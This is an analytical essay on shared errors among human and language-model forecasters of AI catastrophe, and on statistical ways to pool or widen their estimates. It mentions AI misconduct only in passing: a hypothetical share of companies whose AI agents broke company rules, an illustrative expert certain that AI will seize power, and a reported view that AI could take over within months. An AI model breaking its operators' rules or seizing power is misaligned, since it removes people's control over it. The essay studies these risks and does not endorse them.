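In the 2023 study, both groups put the chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at about 90 percent. That agreement may well reflect knowledge, but suppose the evidence supported only 45 percent, and that a catastrophe requires such AI. Both groups' estimates of catastrophe would then be twice as high as they should be. The correct medians would be 10 and 0.06 percent instead of 20 and 0.12, but they would still differ by a factor of about 170, so nobody could have discovered the mistake by studying the disagreement.

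Disagreement also can't reveal a view that nobody in the ensemble represents. Field took the nine statements from the most common objections in 42 interviews with AI experts, so the survey could find patterns only among those ideas. In a written comment, one respondent complained that people blame catastrophic risk on rogue AI and overlook harms to society that build up slowly. None of the nine statements covered that possibility, and someone who held this view might have looked like a sceptic. Some sceptics in the 2023 study also expected humans and AI to merge gradually, which didn't fit neatly into any of the outcomes the organisers asked about.

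The way the organisers recruited and prepared participants could also have kept some views out of the debate. All the sceptics came from one tournament, while the search for concerned participants began with one foundation's staff. Before the debate, the sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of that foundation, and other material that its staff recommended. This gave them a fair chance to understand the case for concern, but it also meant that both groups argued about much the same version of that case and could easily have missed a consideration it left out.

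## Have forecasters, human and machine, been wrong in the same direction?

An error that all forecasters share can be detected only by comparing their forecasts with what happened. The question of AI catastrophe has no answer yet, so the evidence has to come from resolved questions, meaning those whose answers are now known. The people who estimated extinction risk in the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, also forecast nearer-term developments in AI, energy and weapons. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved.

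### Wrong about AI, and wrong about hydrogen

Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to what actually happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
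| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes are related, like the polling errors in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, because better language models raised all the scores. If the outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' would imply 1 in 500. If they were linked as closely as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts. Both groups may therefore have made a single mistake about the general pace of progress rather than four separate ones.

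Both groups also misjudged climate technology, but there they were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. For machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, the median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year. The real figure was 0.01 million, so even the lower median was 32 times the real figure. In both cases, the two medians were closer to each other than to the truth, although some individuals may have been much nearer than their group's median.

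The two mistakes were in opposite directions, so they don't show that forecasters generally expect too little or too much from technology. Nobody can use them to derive a correction factor for catastrophe estimates.

### How much of the error was each person's own?

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the median was more accurate than about 84 percent of the participants. It would not have been if everyone had made the same errors, so much of each person's error was not shared by the others.

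The gain doesn't measure how much shared error was left. Even if half of the variance in people's errors were common to everyone, a large group would gain a lot by cancelling the other half. There was also no evidence that the median beat a simple program that extended the current trend, and only weak evidence that it beat one that assumed nothing would change. Both programs did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

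Expertise made little difference to accuracy within the tournament. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. However, a sample of educated members of the public did far worse than either group.

Accuracy also had almost no correlation with participants' views on existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that neither the more worried nor the less worried participants were clearly better forecasters, which leaves no reason to favour one end of the range on the basis of accuracy. But the accuracy score combined AI with hydrogen, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, so it didn't identify the people who had anticipated AI progress.

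### The same mistake after ChatGPT

The XPT closed before ChatGPT appeared, which might excuse its participants for underestimating AI progress. Later forecasters had seen ChatGPT and still underestimated it, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

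Todd belongs to LEAP, the institute's expert panel, and made the same mistake there, though he was more bullish than most. He forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32 percent by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

An error of this kind emerged during LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Forecasters predicted the length of the longest software task that an AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.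 The three medians were within half an hour of each other, and AI had already passed the public's median with more than seven months of the year left.

Some forecasters made the opposite error and expected progress to be faster than it was. Todd found that what AI company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario, which they later raised to about 75 percent. Even so, the scenario underestimated the biggest AI company's revenue in September 2026. Progress was therefore within the range of published forecasts, but much faster than most forecasters expected.

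Todd's account of his own misses may explain why so many people were wrong in the same direction. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. If many others did the same, one structural assumption could explain dozens of separate misses. Todd chose which forecasts to examine and had argued in public for fast progress, so his selection may favor his side. But his selection agrees with the tournament's results, which he didn't choose.

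### Moving together in November 2026

METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November.

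Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who previously expected it soonest, had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

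Forecasters whose estimates move together may be copying one another or responding to the same news. The timing fits either explanation, but the reasons people gave favour the news. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest source of evidence. People's forecasts also differ more than they probably would if people were simply copying one another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. By his account, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months.

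Even if nobody copied anybody, the new dates depend heavily on one uncertain estimate. If Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI were responsible for four-fifths of that, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2 instead of 1.7. Much of the reason for the revision would then disappear for everyone who relied on the report, because they share the same evidence, like Dietrich and List's jurors.

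The AI Futures Project checked its forecast with several simpler calculations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because one calculation is a simplified version of the group's main model, another extends a graph from Anthropic, and others use people's reports of how much AI speeds up their own work.

The revised forecasts may also share an assumption that METR's report doesn't test. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), who at first largely endorsed the report's findings and their implications, objects that the report covers only the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project's model treats the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, as more of the same research. People who expect a longer wait often think that step will need data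 from other fields, which could be slow to collect, so they can accept all of METR's findings without changing their minds about when superintelligence will arrive.

A forecaster who has made full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way the next revision will go, so a run of revisions in one direction can be a sign that evidence was underused. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast slightly earlier again, and a third revision in November went the same way. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time, so this could be luck. Mowshowitz thinks instead that many people were catching up with evidence they should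 have acted on months before.

LEAP's members changed their forecasts far less, though they answered before METR's report on Anthropic. In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. LEAP also repeated a 2025 question about how AI will rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies' impact, where credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans scores 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Although both averages rose slightly, the participants don't seem to have moved together, since 15 percent raised their forecasts by more than a point and 11 percent lowered them by as much.

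### Three language models, one set of mistakes

Language models can answer thousands of resolved questions, so their shared errors are easier to measure than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models came from three different companies, but the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. All three tended to overestimate the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

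The models' training data may have included some of the answers. When Spiro dropped the 27 percent of questions where this seemed likely, the correlation was still 0.78. Spiro calculates that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. The formula for the accuracy of an average gives 1.2, and the eigenvalue formula for variety gives 1.4.

Some of the correlation is luck, though. Suppose two people who have never met forecast a series of fair coin tosses, and both correctly give heads a 50 percent chance each time. They both have an error of −0.5 when the coin lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails, so their errors have a correlation of 1 even though neither has made a mistake.

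The accuracy of Metaculus's human forecasters limits how much of the 0.77 correlation between the models' errors could be due to this kind of luck. Their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, which includes all the luck in the questions, so the luck can't be larger than that. The models' errors had a variance of about 0.16, of which 0.125 was shared. Subtracting 0.084 from both leaves a variance of about 0.08, of which 0.04 is shared, for a correlation of roughly 0.5. This correction is rough, but it suggests that the models shared many real mistakes, though not as many as the 0.77 implies.

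Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd moved towards the models' answers. But it was also moving towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models had no detectable influence. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence that people are unaffected by the models. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than these models, so they had little reason to copy them.

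Human and model biases were most alike before ChatGPT, when their patterns across five subjects, such as health and geopolitics, had a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, people and models both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25 percentage points. Spiro concludes that the models probably learned human biases from human writing. If so, a model that agrees with a human forecaster may be repeating the forecaster's mistake.

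After ChatGPT's release, the crowd underestimated technology questions by 8 points. The two figures for technology come from just 16 and 8 questions, so they are weak grounds for connecting this result with the other evidence that people underestimated AI.

### Sixteen models and fewer than two voices

Adding more models may not add many more points of view. Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, had 16 models from ten families write assessments of 15 invented psychotherapy patients. The assessments had no right answer, so the study measured their variety rather than their accuracy. It used the Vendi score, which is based on the similarity between each pair of texts and ranges from 1, if all the texts are the same, to the number of texts, if they have nothing in common.

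The 16 models scored 1.69 on average, compared with 1.43 for one model answering repeatedly. Going from one model to 16 therefore added little variety, even in a task chosen because experts reasonably disagree about it. The single-model score is a more useful comparison than 16, because texts about the same patient, written to the same instructions, are bound to be alike. Sixteen human therapists would presumably score far below 16 too, so the low score doesn't mean that 14 of the models were redundant. Which model stood out most depended on which others were in the group.

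How far this carries over to forecasting is uncertain, because two models can describe a patient in similar words and still give different probabilities. But someone who consults several models about AI risk to hear several perspectives may get fewer than they expect.

### Models as simulated experts

The Forecasting Research Institute already uses AI models much as LEAP uses experts. AIRO, its automated forecast of AI risks, began in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Because the models don't tire, the institute can ask them about many outcomes and dates and repeat the exercise whenever there is news. Their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent for Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

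AIRO selects the eligible models that score highest on an index of general capability and allows only one from each model family. The family rule keeps out near-copies, but two companies still supply all four models. Choosing the most capable models could also increase dependence. Vega-Barbas and colleagues cite findings that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

The models may also have learned from the human estimates that AIRO is supposed to supplement. For 2050 and 2100, the models' median forecasts of an AI catastrophe are within a percentage point of those from the XPT's AI experts in 2022, but more than double those from LEAP's experts in 2026. The XPT figures were public for years before these models appeared. The match could be a coincidence, or the same arguments could have led the models to similar estimates. But AIRO's agreement with the XPT's experts can't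 count as independent confirmation until someone rules out that the models learned from the XPT figures.

The institute argues for trusting the models because of their forecasting record. In July 2026 it announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. De Neufville had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he thinks they are close. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which a team of the ten best forecasting bots was statistically level with ten professional forecasters.

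A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points per question behind the professionals, compared with 0.26 for the top ten. If the weaker bots' errors had been unrelated, most should have cancelled out in such a large team. The result suggests that many weak bots were wrong in the same way, though it could also depend on how the organisers combined the forecasts.

Before the models reached parity, superforecasters had questioned what ForecastBench would prove, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) collects their doubts. Many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data helps more than judgement, and the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in these objections, but they are reasonable.

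### What a good record can't reveal

Even an excellent record on every kind of everyday question would be very weak evidence that the models estimate rare events well. Narayanan and Kapoor show this in "AI as Normal Technology" with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that it never reports less than 1 percent, so it reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1 in 100.

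F is the better forecaster, but a scoreboard would take an absurdly long time to show it. Call G's minimum ε, here 0.01. It affects only a fraction ε of the events. On those events, F's average advantage is about ε under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and about ε² under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. Across all events, the advantage shrinks to about ε² or ε³. Meanwhile, luck moves the average score over N forecasts by about √(0.1/N). For the advantage to stand out from the luck, N has to be around

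1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

With ε = 0.01, that is about a hundred million forecasts or a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

That goes too far, because their forecasters answer different questions and very few of the questions concern rare events. Suppose instead that G forecasts 1 percent on each of a thousand questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 percent. G's forecasts imply ten events, but only about five will happen, which is already suspicious. If the true risks are all one in a million, G's forecasts imply three events in 300 questions, and almost certainly none will happen. A smaller exaggeration, such as forecasting 1 in 10,000 when the true risk is one in a million, would take about 30,000 questions to look equally wrong.

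Researchers would need large sets of questions about unlikely events to find out whether forecasters habitually avoid going below 1 percent, and the XPT's 38 resolved questions are not enough. Even a good record on such questions might not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an accurate election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would take that forecast seriously on the strength of the forecaster's election record.

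They also point out that the penalties for the two kinds of mistake are very different. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1 percent to events that never happen loses almost nothing. They expect this to push forecasters towards the high end of the range they consider plausible. They weaken this point in a footnote by adding that the best strategy is to report the mean of the range. The mean can be well above the middle of a lopsided range, but it is also the forecaster's correct overall probability, so reporting it isn't exaggeration.

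### From capabilities to catastrophe

The clearest shared error is that most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was twice as high under rapid progress as with no scenario specified, and the estimate for 2030 was roughly three times as high. An expert who came to expect that much progress might therefore raise their estimates by about as much. In their written reasons to the Forecasting Research Institute, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

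AIRO's models raised their estimates less, but in response to a milder change. When each model assumed that AI capability in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the combined estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

Doubling or tripling an estimate is a serious correction, but it is small compared with the more than 160-fold gap between the sceptical and concerned groups in the 2023 study. Most of their disagreement was about what very capable AI would do and how people would respond. Hardly any forecasting questions on those subjects have been resolved, so forecasters could share an error much larger than a factor of two or three, in either direction.

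The few results that exist are a reason not to raise catastrophe estimates in proportion to how far AI has exceeded forecasts on tests. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. They were right about that, even though they underestimated what AI would be able to do.

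## How can estimates be combined or widened to allow for shared assumptions?

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress could see their mistake once the results came in, but nobody can check a catastrophe estimate that way. Anyone who combines several such estimates therefore has to decide beforehand how much the estimators' assumptions overlap. Choosing a pooling rule, a formula that turns several probabilities into one, amounts to such a decision.

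### Two experts, several answers

Lohn imagines two experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 15 and 20 percent. Suppose that each has separate evidence, and that both thought a catastrophe as likely as not before they saw any of it. In odds, or p/(1 − p), their estimates are 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 and 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Separate pieces of evidence multiply, so the combined odds are

0.176 × 0.25 = 0.044, a probability of 4.2 percent.

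This is lower than either estimate because each expert has reasons for doubt that the other lacks.

Now suppose they have read the same papers and only weigh them differently. Multiplying would count the papers twice. For this case Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the odds:

√(0.176 × 0.25) = 0.210, a probability of 17.4 percent.

The combined estimate depends on the experts' starting probability as well as on how much their evidence overlaps. If both experts began at 1 percent and moved to 15 and 20 percent, each has found evidence for a catastrophe. If their evidence is separate, you multiply their odds and divide once by the starting odds, to avoid counting those twice, which gives 81 percent.

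All these answers come from one formula in log-odds:

combined = start + c × (average − start).

Here c is 1 if everyone has the same evidence and equals the number of people if everyone's evidence is separate. Between these extremes, c is the effective number of estimates for an average, if the evidence follows a bell curve and has the same correlation r between every pair of people. With a correlation of 0.5 and a starting point of 50 percent, the two experts' estimates combine to 11 percent.

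The choice of rule matters more when the estimates are far apart. The table compares Lohn's two experts with the final medians of the sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study.

| Way of combining | 15% and 20% | 0.12% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 17.5% | 10.1% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| Separate evidence, starting from 50% | 4.2% | 0.03% |
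| Separate evidence, starting from 1% | 81% | 2.9% |

The ordinary average suits someone who thinks that one of the two groups has the right probability but can't tell which. None of the methods in the table corrects a mistake that both groups make. If a false assumption has doubled everyone's odds, logarithmic pooling gives odds twice as high as they should be, and multiplying two people's odds gives a result four times as high as it should be.

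Lohn also applies two rules that keep ignorance separate from probability. Suppose neither expert assigns anything to ignorance, so that the first is 15 percent certain of catastrophe and 85 percent certain of safety. Multiplying the experts' figures gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on safety and 0.29 for contradiction. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, which again gives 4.2 percent. Under Yager's rule, the contradiction counts as ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is then only 3 percent, but its plausibility, the share that nobody has ruled out, is 32 percent.

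If the experts' remaining 85 and 80 percent represented ignorance instead of certainty that we are safe, both rules would give a belief of 32 percent and a plausibility of 100 percent. The same two estimates can therefore support a belief of 3 or 32 percent, depending on which of these the experts meant, and surveys rarely include that question.

Both rules are meant for independent experts, and Lohn calls their strange and varied results an important shortcoming. An example based on one by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh illustrates this. One expert is 99 percent certain that AI will seize power, and another is 99 percent certain that people will use AI to cause a disaster instead. Each leaves 1 percent for no disaster. That is the only outcome both consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it certain. Yager's rule gives almost total ignorance. Neither result reflects the experts' shared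 belief that some kind of disaster is 99 percent likely.

### Pushing an average away from 50 percent

Forecasters who hold different pieces of evidence know more together than any of them does alone, so their combined probability should often be further from 50 percent than the average of their estimates. Extremizing adjusts for this by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor above one. This is the formula above with a starting point of 50 percent and c greater than 1.

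A starting point of 50 percent is hard to defend for a catastrophe, though it may be sensible for a contest between two competitors. The median LEAP expert in 2026 put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 5 percent. Extremizing from 50 percent with c = 2 lowers this to 0.28 percent. If the experts would have said 1 percent before they considered the evidence, the same factor should raise the estimate to 21.5 percent. An analyst therefore needs to know where the experts started to tell whether to raise or lower the estimate.

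Where forecasters answer many questions, researchers can choose the extremizing factor by finding the value that would have given the best scores. But a factor that works when forecasters' errors are mostly independent makes a shared error worse. Superforecasters in the XPT gave a 2.3 percent chance to the gold-medal performance that AI achieved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Extremizing with a factor of two would have lowered that to 0.06 percent.

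### Asking people what others will say

People who share some evidence may each have private information too. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, try to separate the shared information from the private by asking each respondent for a best estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates.

Suppose many analysts estimate what share of companies have had an AI agent break a company rule. All of them have read a report that suggests 20 percent. Each has also examined a separate sample of companies, and the samples average 40 percent, the true share. If the analysts give the report and their own samples equal weight, their average estimate is 30 percent. Adding more analysts who have read the report won't raise this average, because the report would pull their estimates down too.

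Each analyst knows that the others have read the report but not what they found in their samples. Her best guess is that their samples resemble her own estimate. The guesses therefore average 25 percent, halfway between 20 and 30. The simplest version of the method, called minimal pivoting, adds the gap between estimates and guesses to the average estimate:

30 + (30 − 25) = 35 percent.

A full correction would divide the gap by the weight people gave their private evidence. That weight is one-half here, so the answer would be 30 + 5/0.5 = 40 percent. In practice nobody knows the weight, and minimal pivoting cautiously sets it to one. Rilling (2024) proposes a more aggressive correction in *Neutral Pivoting*.

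In *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, Palley reports three experiments, one in a controlled setting and two with real-world forecasts. Overall, minimal pivoting could significantly outperform the plain average, but it worked less well when the answer was near either end of the scale. In an experiment where people estimated how often a biased coin would land heads, Palley and Soll found it most effective when the true figure was close to one-half. It may therefore help less with AI catastrophe estimates, many of which are close to zero.

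Pivoting would be easy to try, since participants in the XPT already had to predict one another's answers. It could help where some people know things that others don't, such as employees of AI companies who have worked with unreleased systems. But if everyone has the same evidence, people's estimates will match their guesses about others' estimates, and there will be nothing to correct. The guesses will also be uninformative if people repeat a median they have seen in the news. And if the private evidence misleads everyone in the same way, pivoting will move the estimate towards the error.

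### Changing who is in the ensemble

An analyst can choose which estimates to combine and how much weight to give each, instead of adjusting the result. Suppose eight forecasters reach 5 percent using versions of Carlsmith's chain of premises, and two others reach 0.5 percent, each by a different line of reasoning. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights gives 3.2 percent. If each of the three lines of reasoning gets a third of the weight, the eight forecasters share one third, and the combined estimate falls to 1.1 percent.

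It is hard to decide which estimates count as the same line of reasoning. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report all used his six premises but reached very different overall estimates, so counting them as one opinion would discard real disagreement about the premises. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that climate scientists have no settled answer either. They also cite work from 2018 in which choosing models for performance without considering dependence could produce a less accurate average than choosing at random. A panel of the forecasters with the best scores might likewise all reason in the same way.

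Recruiting someone who rejects a common premise may be more useful than recruiting another specialist who shares it. If ten specialists' errors each have a variance of 1 and any two have a correlation of 0.5, the error of their average has a variance of 0.55. An eleventh such specialist lowers it only to 0.545. An outsider whose errors have twice the variance but are uncorrelated with the specialists' lowers it to 0.47, even when all eleven estimates are weighted equally.

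The 2023 study recruited people largely for how high or low their estimates were. Organisers could instead recruit by premise, looking for people who doubt that AI systems will seek power or who expect danger to come from a gradual loss of control, and ask them all the same question. Some would have rejected a premise without working out what follows, so their estimates might be poor. Organisers also can't look for critics of a premise that nobody has noticed.

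Recruiting this way would probably widen the spread, which people might mistake for a loss of knowledge. Jebeile and Barberousse (2021) argue in *Model spread and progress in climate modelling* that a wider spread can instead mean that an ensemble of models now covers a source of error it used to leave out. Climate models have improved for decades without converging, partly because newer ones include more processes that scientists understand poorly. Jebeile and Barberousse therefore consider it more important for models to be independent than for their results to agree.

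### Varying the assumptions on purpose

In a perturbed parameter ensemble, researchers run one climate model many times with different values for its uncertain numbers, such as those that control how clouds form. Carslaw, Regayre and colleagues (2026), in *The importance and future development of perturbed parameter ensembles*, describe global studies that changed as few as three of these numbers and others that changed more than 70. Researchers change several at once because two settings may have an effect together that neither has alone.

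Running a climate model takes a lot of computing time, so researchers can't try every combination of parameter values. They typically make five to ten runs for each parameter and train a fast statistical model, called an emulator, to predict the results of the rest. This lets them use about a hundred runs in place of millions.

In some studies, changing the settings of a single model produced as wide a range of results as comparing many different models. This suggests that the multi-model range does not capture all of the uncertainty. Varying the settings also helps to find faults in a model's structure, because if no combination reproduces what scientists have observed, something other than the settings must be wrong.

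An analyst could do the same for AI risk by running a chain like Carlsmith's with every defensible combination of inputs. This would extend Carlsmith's own test of high and low values for his premises. The range would depend on which inputs the analyst could defend rather than on who answered a survey, and the results would also show which inputs matter most. The analyst could then vary the structure, for example by replacing the chain with a set of barriers or a race between safety research and catastrophe. AI models could supply the estimates for hundreds of versions, but the models' errors are strongly correlated.

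Climate scientists narrow the range again by discarding model versions that don't fit the observations, but an analyst of AI risk would be left with whatever range the inputs produced. Running a chain more times also won't produce a kind of disaster that its steps leave out.

### What earthquake scientists do when their models agree

People who design buildings for earthquakes rely on ground-motion models, which use an earthquake's size and distance to predict how hard the ground will shake. Because several models may be reasonable, analysts arrange them as weighted branches of a "logic tree" and calculate the hazard along each branch.

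Douglas, in *Capturing geographically-varying uncertainty in earthquake ground motion models*, describes how this can go wrong. For the western United States, analysts working on the national hazard model had five recent, well-regarded models to choose from. They used all five but concluded in 2014 that the results were too similar. The developers had worked with similar data and methods, and had interacted a great deal along the way. The analysts therefore gave each model two extra branches, one with stronger shaking and one with weaker. They multiplied or divided the prediction by

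exp[0.4 × √(n/N)].

N is the number of earthquakes behind the model for a given range of sizes and distances, and n is the number of magnitude 7 or more less than 10 kilometres away, which are usually the rarest in the data. For those, N equals n and the factor is 1.49, so the upper branch has about 50 percent more shaking. Where N is 16 times n, the factor is 1.11.

This is a simple version of the "backbone" approach, in which analysts start with one or a few good models and deliberately scale them up and down. Douglas prefers it to collecting published models because it makes the assumed uncertainty visible. But he criticises the 2014 factor because its starting value of 50 percent seems arbitrary. A model based on one very large earthquake gets the same extra uncertainty for such events as a model based on hundreds. In the version he proposes for Europe, the range starts wide where there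 are no local records and narrows as records accumulate.

Published models can be a particularly bad guide to uncertainty where few exist. If analysts weight each model by the chance that it is the best one, a region with a single model gets no uncertainty, even though having a single model often means that data are scarce. Douglas also compared studies of the same places. For Mühleberg in Switzerland, he estimated that a Europe-wide study allowed for a typical error of a factor of 1.2 in its ground-motion models, while a detailed study of the site allowed for a factor of 1.5.

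A backbone for AI risk might start with the LEAP experts' 5 percent and add branches with odds ten times lower and ten times higher, giving 0.5, 5 and 34 percent. The factor of ten would be as arbitrary as the earthquake analysts' 50 percent, but everyone could see and dispute it. Like the variance correction, it widens the range without showing whether the centre is wrong.

Widening can also raise the overall risk estimate. The ordinary average of the three branches is 13 percent, more than double the middle estimate of 5 percent. Similarly, large uncertainty about earthquake models can make the average predicted shaking more than twice the median. If the 5 percent already includes the experts' doubts, replacing it with 13 percent would count those doubts twice. An official could keep 5 percent as the probability and use the outer branches to see whether a decision would change.

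Regulators rely on structured expert panels to assess earthquake hazard at important sites such as nuclear plants. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the procedure for the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The process is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). It aims to represent the "centre, body and range" of the interpretations that experts could technically defend. A panel that only averaged its members' favourite models would not achieve this if every member had overlooked the same reasonable alternative.

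An AI panel working to this standard would have to write down the highest and lowest values that a competent person could defend for each step, including values that no member believes. Douglas suggests judging a range by whether a later earthquake study of the same place gives one that broadly overlaps with it. Organisers could test an AI panel in a similar way by running a second one with different members. Overlap would show that the range didn't depend on who its members were, but two panels that had read the same literature could still leave out the same possibility. Earthquake scientists can also use recordings of real shaking to decide which values are defensible, while AI panels would have to settle much of this by argument.

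### Leaving room for a faulty argument

A range can also be too narrow because everyone trusts the same argument. Allowing for the chance that the argument is flawed, as Ord and colleagues do, can correct this. In their example, a report puts a risk at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

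A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably optimistic. One analysis of medical research estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A safety study for a particle collider in New York used an argument with about 30 steps to put the annual risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 3 in 1,000 chance of containing one. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers found a gap in the reasoning, repaired it, and still concluded that the risk was tiny.

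This correction changes extreme estimates the most. If there is a 10 percent chance that the argument behind Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent is unsound, and the risk in that case would be 20 percent, the combined estimate drops to 92 percent. The same allowance raises an estimate of 5 percent only to 6.5 percent.

An argument is no less likely to be flawed because more people accept it. Ten forecasters who rely on one argument with a 10 percent chance of being flawed will all be wrong together 10 percent of the time. Two independent arguments for the same conclusion, each with a 10 percent chance of being flawed, will both fail only 1 percent of the time. This is why Ord and colleagues approve of a later collider study that gave several independent reasons why black holes would be harmless. A case for low or high AI risk would likewise be stronger if it didn't rest entirely on one assumption,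 such as slow adoption for low risk or AI seeking power for high risk.

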